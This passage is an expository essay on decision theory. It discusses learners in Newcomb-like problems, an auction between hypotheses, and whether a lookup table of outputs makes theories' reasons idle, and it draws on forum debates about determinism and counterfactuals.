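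A learner may also never settle on a policy. In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, the traveller earns 10 for avoiding Death and nothing for meeting him, and Death knows how likely the traveller is to choose each city. Choosing each city half the time is the best policy and the only ratifiable one. A learner who always goes to whichever city currently looks better, apart from occasional experiments, can't settle on that policy, since she never chooses the cities equally often. Learners with smoother rules found the right mixture in a modified version of the problem, as long as they became less random slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues constructed another problem, with three actions, where even those learners provably never settle.

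Assigning values to policies instead of actions would avoid the mistake in Newcomb's problem. The learner would compare a run of consistent one-boxing with a run of consistent two-boxing, and see that the first yields 10 and the second 5. This works only if the predictor responds to the policy she is currently trying out. If the predictor judged her by her whole history, short trials could mislead her. Aryal and colleagues' agent also evaluates whole policies, and it takes one box whenever that is better. But they gave it the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it didn't have to learn either.

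### An auction between hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues drop regret altogether. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, no deterministic learner can keep her regret per round below ¼. Suppose she takes the certain ½ in a fraction q of the rounds, so that she averages q/2. Always taking the certain option would average ½. By the standard definition of regret, always taking the risky option would average q, since it would have paid 1 in every round where she took the certain one. Her regret per round is therefore the larger of ½ and q, minus q/2. It is lowest, at ¼, when q = ½, but she then averages only ¼. If she always takes the certain option, her average and her regret both rise to ½. A learner with an unpredictable coin could avoid regret, but Oesterheld and colleagues find it implausible that rationality should require randomising.

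Their alternative is to hold an auction before each decision. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward, which can't exceed its current wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays what it promised and receives whatever reward the agent gets. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so none is permanently excluded, but the total allowance per round shrinks towards zero. A hypothesis that promises 1 from the risky option wins a round, earns nothing and loses what it paid. One that promises ½ from the certain option always breaks even, and the agent comes to follow its advice in nearly every round.

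More generally, if some option guarantees a given reward and an efficient hypothesis can identify that option, the agent's long-run average reward is at least that high. She learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem without asking what the other action would have paid. Two such agents can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but they can also settle on nearly any other pattern of play that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves.

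The guarantee doesn't cover any particular early round, and traps remain a problem because the agent aims only at the current reward. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that if the hypotheses include everything computable within a given time limit, then, apart from trivial cases, no agent that meets their standard can run within that limit. Their auction always takes longer than the hypotheses it chooses between, though only slightly.

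## If the winning response is fixed for each situation, is anything being decided?

Suppose Dai's selector has CDT, EDT and FDT on its list and works perfectly on Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Parfit's hitchhiker. A short table can then list everything its follower does in those three problems.

| Situation | What she does | Theories that recommend it |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Takes one box | EDT, FDT |
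| Smoking lesion | Smokes | CDT, FDT |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, safe in the city | Pays the driver | FDT |

The agent could look up each answer in the table. If somebody crossed out the right-hand column, she would still do the same things and win the same amounts. So a complete selector seems to be just a list of situations and outputs, and the theories' reasons seem only to label the entries. In some environments even the entries don't matter, because the payoff depends on what the agent is and none of her options changes it. It is then hard to see what she is deciding, or why she needs a decision theory.

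### What the labels do

If each of the three problems offers two options, there are 2³ = 8 possible tables, and any theory that picks exactly one option in each problem produces one of them. Many theories share a table. For example, the selector and FDT have the same one, so watching an agent on these problems couldn't reveal which of the two she follows. If the problems are fair, agents following either one also earn the same. An environment that pays agents for the theory they run, or a predictor who has to prove what an agent will do, could still treat them differently.

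The labels matter to anybody who has to write the table. Newcomb's problem is really a family of problems, with K dollars in the transparent box, M dollars at stake in the opaque one, and a predictor who is right with probability p. An EDT agent takes one box if

pM > K + (1 − p)M, which means p > ½ + K/(2M).

A table covering 100 values each of K, M and p would need a million entries. The inequality gives all of them, and it also covers values that aren't in the table.

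The labels also show how to continue the table. EDT and FDT both explain the entry "takes one box", but if we add a row in which both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million, a follower of EDT takes both boxes and a follower of FDT takes one. The old rows don't determine the new one, so crossing out the labels is harmless only if the table already covers every situation the agent will meet. In that case, the labels can still explain why the entries are right, but they no longer affect what she does.

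### Prizes that no choice affects

Two of the mirror-image problems in *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* award $1 million for using a named theory. The poster notes that these problems don't need a second box. The agent gets the same amount whatever she does.

The agent has nothing to decide here. All the options are worth the same to her, so every theory permits all of them. We can still compare the payoffs V(T, E) of different theories and find that one is $1 million ahead, but that comparison doesn't evaluate the theories' advice. In drnickbone's Discrimination problem, the million depends on the agent's theory and a further $1,000 depends on whether she takes the second box, so her decision affects only the $1,000.

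In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the agent's choice makes a difference to her payoff. Suppose the predictor is perfect and she considers taking both boxes instead of one. If the contents of the boxes stay as they are, the change gains her $1,000. If the prediction changes with her choice, it costs her $999,000. Causal theorists and their opponents disagree about which figure is relevant, but neither is zero. The worry about pointless options therefore applies to prizes for using a named theory but not to problems with predictors in general.

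### Floating to the ground

The forum post *Decision Theory Anti-realism* gives a more general reason to think that nothing is being decided in Newcomb's problem. The poster thinks there is no fact about which decision theory is best, and that arguments about it are more like arguments about the best programming language than about the chemical structure of benzene. One could define the better theory as the one whose recommendations lead to better outcomes, but the poster thinks this works only because the different ways of understanding a choice agree in everyday life.

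The poster imagines somebody who has fallen off the Empire State Building and is passing the fifth floor. Floating Decision Theory gives the same recommendations as CDT in every other case, but here it recommends that she float gently to the ground. Floating would be better than falling, but nobody would count this recommendation in the theory's favour, because she can't choose to float.

The poster thinks Newcomb's problem has a similar defect. If the predictor can't be wrong, the agent physically can't take a different number of boxes than she does. The poster grants that this is true of every real choice, apart from quantum randomness, and that we often find it useful to treat choices as free anyway. Newcomb's problem is unusual because we have to treat the agent's choice as free while also assuming that it isn't.

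One commenter replied that a decision theory only has to handle the options an agent has. If floating is one of them, she should float, and it makes sense to ask what she should do if she suddenly remembers she is wearing flying boots. If it isn't, whoever described the problem made the mistake. This seems right about Floating Decision Theory, but it leaves open whether a perfectly predictable agent has two options or one.

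A useful test is what would happen if an agent decided on each option. The falling woman who decides to float still hits the ground, whereas an agent who decides to take both boxes gets both. *Possibility and Could-ness* describes planning in a way that fits this test. A planning algorithm keeps track of which states it has found a way to reach from where it starts. It first labels its own actions "reachable", then gives the same label to any state those actions lead to. On this account, "I could take both boxes" refers to a label the algorithm uses while comparing its options, and the label is useful even if the comparison can come out only one way. Floating never gets the label because no movement of the falling woman's body leads to it.

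The poster's argument also needs a perfect predictor, but causal and evidential theorists disagree just as much about Newcomb's problem when the predictor is right 99% of the time. Some agents then do the opposite of what she predicted, so the prediction doesn't make either choice impossible. Determinism might still rule out the choice an agent doesn't make, but then it would do the same for someone choosing lunch, and we don't usually conclude that nobody can choose lunch well or badly.

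### Does a program decide?

Commenters on the post argued about whether a deterministic agent decides at all. One said that agents only observe what happens, and that this sometimes feels like making a decision. Another answered that robot cars decide what to do, that an engineer can see exactly how the code selects an action if the code is readable, and that running it affects the world outside the car. The first commenter agreed that cars decide in the sense of following their programming, but said a car can't do something its code and inputs don't force it to do. The reply was that nothing forces the car, because what the code does is what the car does.

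In his 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher defended a similar position, that choices can exist even in a deterministic universe, without a free will that is exempt from determinism. The philosopher Geert Keil disagrees. His *Welche Fähigkeiten gäbe es in einer deterministischen Welt?* defends what Helen Steward named "agency incompatibilism", the view that a deterministic world would contain no actions and no powers to act. Romy Jaster and Ansgar Beckermann reply that determinism rules out only a very specific kind of ability, which free will doesn't require.

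Keil's view would matter a great deal for responsibility and blame, but less for ranking decision theories. If a deterministic program that runs EDT earns more money in Newcomb's problem than one that runs CDT, that is true whether or not we call either program an agent.

### What would have happened otherwise?

Even if a deterministic program does make decisions, judging one requires knowing what would have happened if the program had done something else. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* considers a deterministic procedure in a deterministic environment. The procedure will select exactly one action, so it isn't clear what it means to ask about the others. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* describes the same difficulty in terms of source code. If a program returns X when given certain observations, then a world in which it returns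 Y when given the same observations contains a contradiction, much like a world in which 2 + 2 is 5.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed's example Betting on the Past shows how much the answer can matter, even without a predictor. In a deterministic world, an agent must take one of two bets on whether the world was, in the distant past, in a state that would eventually lead her to take Bet 2.

| | The past leads to Bet 2 | The past leads to Bet 1 |
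|---|---|---|
| Take Bet 1 | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Take Bet 2 | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

A CDT agent takes Bet 1 because it is $9 better in each column and nothing she does now can cause the past to be different. But anybody who takes Bet 1 loses $1, because the proposition is then false, while anybody who takes Bet 2 wins $1. The $10 win and the $10 loss never occur. The dominant act therefore loses money with certainty, even though nobody predicts or punishes the choice.

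Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, thinks Newcomb's problem supports CDT and Ahmed's examples support EDT, so neither theory gets every case right. He proposes judging an option by how likely a good outcome is in possible worlds where the agent takes it and everything her decision doesn't causally affect stays as it actually is. Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, defends CDT in related cases, where the agent already knows the consequences of her choice. He argues that some of the supposed problems for CDT aren't problems, and that others are instead problems for theories of subjunctive supposition, that is, theories of what would be true if something else were.

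If Gallow is right to separate the two subjects, an agent needs more than a decision theory to fill in a table of outputs. She also needs an account of what would follow from options she won't take. FDT's missing map of dependencies is one example of this need, and CDT and EDT require such an account too. EDT's is the simplest because it uses ordinary conditional probabilities, but its defenders then have to explain away cases such as the smoking lesion.

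### Eight ways for a theory to be better

*Decision Theory Anti-realism* lists eight possible meanings of "XDT is better than YDT." Depending on the meaning, we compare the theories by varying the agent's act, the theory she adopts, her makeup (her program or brain), or her programmer's choices. The table applies each meaning to CDT and EDT in two familiar problems.

| What varies | Which comparison to make | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
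|---|---|---|---|
| Act | A miracle at the moment of choice makes the agent act as each theory prescribes | CDT | CDT |
| Act | Actual agents who tend to choose what each theory favours | EDT | EDT |
| Theory | Actual agents who adopt each theory | EDT | CDT |
| Makeup | A miracle gives the agent a makeup that behaves as each theory prescribes | EDT | CDT |
| Makeup | A miracle gives the agent a makeup that applies each theory | EDT | CDT |
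| Makeup | Agents whose makeup inclines them to adopt each theory | EDT | CDT |
| Programmer | Programmers whose code prefers each theory's option | EDT | CDT |
| Programmer | Programmers who are inclined to adopt each theory themselves | Tie | Tie |

The poster names a winner only for the two comparisons of acts. If a miracle overrides the agent's program at the last moment, the prediction may no longer be accurate, so taking both boxes always gains $1,000 and CDT wins. If we instead compare how actual people fare after making each choice, EDT wins, which is essentially the definition of EDT, according to the poster.

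The other entries follow from the two problems if the agent's makeup is fixed before the predictor examines it, agents act on the theories they hold, and the lesion is independent of anyone's theory or code. One-boxers then find the box full, and smokers get their $1,000 of enjoyment without harming their health. The bottom row is a tie because a CDT programmer working before the prediction can see that writing one-boxing code will cause the predictor to fill the box, so she writes the same code as an EDT programmer. Both also write code that smokes, since what a programmer writes is no evidence about who has the lesion.

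The poster is right that the meaning matters, but most of the meanings give the same winner on these two problems. FDT, which one-boxes and smokes, matches the winner in every row except the two that compare acts. Its case against CDT depends on rejecting the miracle at the moment of choice, and its case against EDT depends on not giving non-smokers credit for the good health they would have had anyway.

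The remaining rows give different results in more contrived problems. The poster suggests demons who punish agents for applying a theory, or for having a programmer who adopted it. If a demon fines anyone who does CDT's calculation but not an agent who picks the same options out of habit, CDT does worse when we compare makeups that apply the theory than when we compare makeups that merely behave like it.

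A miracle at the moment of choice differs in timing from a miracle that makes the agent apply a theory, though one commenter couldn't see much difference between them. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds to a change in the agent's makeup, but she has already made her prediction before the moment of choice. V(T, E), the expected payoff of an agent who follows T, corresponds most closely to a miracle that makes the agent apply T. Comparing actual followers gives the same result only if they don't differ in other ways. If rich people happened to like EDT, for instance, its followers would be richer for reasons unrelated to its advice.

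The same commenter thought the poster had overlooked a larger problem with the word "outcomes". Agents can care about how they decide as well as what they get. Suppose a man buys a luxury sedan for $10,000, pays $5 to swap it for a Harley-Davidson, pays another $5 to swap that for a sports car, and sells the sports car for $9,995. He has lost $15 and has no vehicle. This looks like a standard example of irrational preferences, but he got to drive three interesting vehicles. An agent might similarly value a simple or cautious way of choosing for its own sake. Her payoff would then depend on her theory even in a problem where nobody examines her, and a ranking that suited her might not suit anyone else.

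The poster also goes too far in claiming that nothing remains to debate once we say exactly what we want from a decision theory. Even after we choose a criterion, it can be hard to find out whether any theory meets it. Skalse and Fallenstein both fixed a criterion before they started, and it still took a proof to show that no theory does.

### Judging acts and judging algorithms

In the discussion of *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a commenter suggested that CDT identifies the most rational action in a particular situation, while FDT and UDT identify the most rational algorithm across all situations. On this view, Newcomb's problem looks paradoxical because a rational algorithm takes an irrational action, but there is no contradiction because the algorithm and the action are judged separately. The commenter mentioned that similar ideas have come up about mutually assured destruction. Being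 disposed to retaliate against a nuclear attack may prevent one, even if retaliating would achieve nothing.

Another commenter was puzzled that people could prefer an algorithm that leaves them to die in the desert, when everybody agrees that dying there is worse than paying for a ride. Someone replied by asking whether "better" refers to the outcome of one decision or of using an algorithm generally. An agent who has already reached the city loses $1,000 by paying the driver, but an agent still in the desert is much better off being one who pays.

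This distinction describes the disagreement well but doesn't settle it. Yudkowsky and Soares intend FDT as advice about what to do now, so they wouldn't accept that an FDT agent makes an irrational choice at the end of a rational process. The distinction also assumes that an agent can have an algorithm in a stronger sense than a person usually does. The commenter who drew it pointed out that somebody who "pre-commits" to washing the dishes tomorrow still has to decide tomorrow whether to wash them. Her earlier resolution is then only advice from her past self. If that is how people work, judging a person's algorithm means judging a long series of acts, any of which she could reconsider.

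### Standards and procedures

A decision theory can be a standard for what makes a choice right or a procedure for reaching one. By CDT's standard, a choice is right if no alternative has better expected effects. CDT's procedure is to estimate each option's effects and pick the best. Somebody can accept the standard without recommending the procedure. Before Newcomb's predictor makes her prediction, installing a procedure that one-boxes has better expected effects than installing CDT's own, so CDT's standard favors installing the one-boxing procedure.

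A lookup table is a procedure, and the labels beside its entries refer to standards. Crossing out the labels would not change what the agent does, but nobody could then say why the entry for Newcomb's problem is "one box". A causal theorist and a functional theorist agree on every output and payoff but still disagree about the agent. The causal theorist can say that the table's builder was right to write that entry but the agent is wrong to act on it, while the functional theorist will say that both are right.

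A standard doesn't have to be usable as a procedure. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* looks for a precise definition of a process that takes a description of a problem and identifies the best available decision. The process "could not be run", but defining it would show that we fully understood the question. A complete selector is also impractical to run, but it would clearly define success if we could agree on how to measure V.

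Real agents may be unable to follow a standard exactly even when they accept it. In *Decision Theory Without Luminosity*, Isaacs and Levinstein point out that people are imperfectly reliable at identifying their own credences, utilities and available acts, and therefore at identifying what a decision theory prescribes. But they argue that a theory can still give guidance based on facts the agent has no access to. It can guarantee that she acts in line with some truth, however uncertain she is about it. If that works, an agent can sometimes match the right table without knowing which row she is in.

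The distinction between standards and procedures also matters if normative anti-realism is true. The causal theorist and the functional theorist in front of the table would then have nothing to disagree about, because no standard would be the correct one, but there would still be a fact about which procedure earns the most in a given list of environments. *Realism and Rationality* (bmgarfinkel, 2019) argues that anti-realism, which is common among LessWrong's members, is in tension with some of their own research, and that rejecting realism may mean giving up more than people realise. Work on procedures seems less open to this charge than work on standards, although saying that we ought to use the highest-earning procedure relies on a standard again.

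### Chemistry and computers

A commenter on *Decision Theory Anti-realism* compared decision theory to the study of materials before modern chemistry. People had the classical elements, metalworking, distillation and alchemy, each useful for some purposes, and it might have seemed that no single way of thinking about materials was best. Then they discovered chemical elements and molecules, and could describe materials far more accurately. Decision theory has already produced probability theory, utility theory and Nash equilibrium, and the commenter expected recent work on UDT and related ideas to lead to more. Another commenter replied that chemistry only moved the question to physics, and physicists still haven't settled what the world is ultimately made of.

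The comparison with chemistry gives us a reason to keep looking, but it doesn't show that we'll find a universal winner. Chemistry succeeded partly because everybody could check its predictions, whereas theorists who agree on every payoff in Newcomb's problem can still disagree about what to do. Skalse's construction will also apply to any new abstraction that always permits some choice, however good that abstraction is.

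The poster had supported anti-realism by comparing decision theories to models of computation. Nobody asks whether the Turing machine or the register machine is the true model, because each is useful for some questions. A commenter replied that computer scientists do rank these models, by studying what each can do and when two are equivalent. The commenter expected decision theories to form a similar partial order, with some better than others for anyone able to implement them.

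Models of computation are a good analogy for dominance. A finite automaton, which has a fixed amount of memory, can't recognise the sequences made up of some 0s followed by the same number of 1s. A Turing machine can recognise them, along with everything the automaton can, so it weakly dominates the automaton. Turing machines and register machines tie. No model is the most powerful. A Turing machine with an oracle for the ordinary halting problem can't solve the halting problem for machines with the same oracle, and adding a stronger oracle creates another unsolvable problem, just as each patched theory X+ has its own diagonal problem.

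The analogy fails in one respect. Decision theorists don't agree on which environments count or when the payoffs start, whereas computer scientists agree that a model's power is the set of problems it can solve. Another commenter asked what it means for a theory to be "straight up better" before anyone specifies a criterion, and doubted that most decision theorists see themselves as comparing useful tools. People who argue about whether EDT commits them to cooperating with agents elsewhere in the multiverse seem to be arguing about what is rational, regardless of what anyone wants to build.

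### Who fills in the table?

If an agent only looks up her answers, the one deciding may be the builder who wrote them. The builder certainly has something to decide. If the list includes both Newcomb's problem and Newcomb's Revenge, she has to judge how often each will come up. She also can't choose the entries separately, because what happens in Newcomb's Revenge depends on the entry for Newcomb's problem.

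The builder's decision can be easier than the agent's, because CDT, EDT and FDT all give her the same advice about Newcomb's problem if she works before any prediction is made. But suppose the predictor examines the programmer before she starts work, and fills the opaque box only if she is the kind of person who writes one-boxing code. She then faces a Newcomb problem of her own, and the dispute between the theories returns. If she cares about the agent's winnings, a causal theorist will tell her that the box is already full or empty, so she may as well write code that takes both boxes.

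How much of the decision moves from the agent to the builder also depends on what the builder wrote. If she recorded an answer for every situation, the agent only looks it up. If she wrote a rule, such as the inequality for Newcomb's problem, the agent has to apply it to amounts she may never have thought about. Similarly, a robot car's engineers decide in general terms how it should respond to obstacles, but they don't decide that it should brake for a particular cyclist. The program works that out when it runs, and it would have done something else if the cyclist had been further away.

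### Working out a fixed answer

According to Evans (2024), if determinism is true, the outcome of any deliberation is the only one that was ever available, which gives us reason to doubt that we have the freedom we seem to have. Yet an agent who doesn't know the outcome still has to find it. *The Ultimate Source* traces the feeling of freedom to not knowing which decision one will make and to having a planning algorithm that labels the options as reachable. Both are compatible with a fixed result. *Initial Thoughts on Dissolving “Couldness”* also points out that an algorithm can compare the consequences of several actions even though its choice is determined, and tentatively attributes the sense of being able to take any of them to a paradox of self-reference.

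An agent can't always escape this ignorance by asking somebody who knows. Consider a program that reads a slip of paper and then chooses boxes. It takes both boxes if the slip says "one box", and takes one if the slip says "both boxes" or is blank. These responses are fixed, and anybody who reads the code can predict what the program will do. But nobody can write a correct prediction on the slip, because writing either one changes the input and makes the prediction false. So an output can be fixed, and known to an observer, even though nobody can tell the program what it will be.

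Most agents aren't so contrary, and some could be told what they will do. A one-boxer who reads an accurate note saying that she will take one box may still take it. The note was accurate because of the reasoning that leads her to one-box, whether the predictor simulated that reasoning or inferred its result. If her reasoning had favoured taking both boxes, the note would have been different. Deliberation produces the answer, so an agent who knows that the answer is fixed still needs to deliberate, just as someone who knows that a sum has only one correct total still needs to add it up.

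It is less clear whose deliberation fills the box. In *Notes on can you control the past*, Soares says the box is full because "The Algorithm" one-boxes. He regards himself as a whole person wrapped around that algorithm, and the predictor was looking at a different instance of it. He therefore doesn't think he personally controls the past, but he thinks his decision procedure controls the future in front of each of its instances. A causal theorist could agree with all of this and still take both boxes, reasoning that the agent is one of those instances and that the instance that determined the box's contents has already finished.
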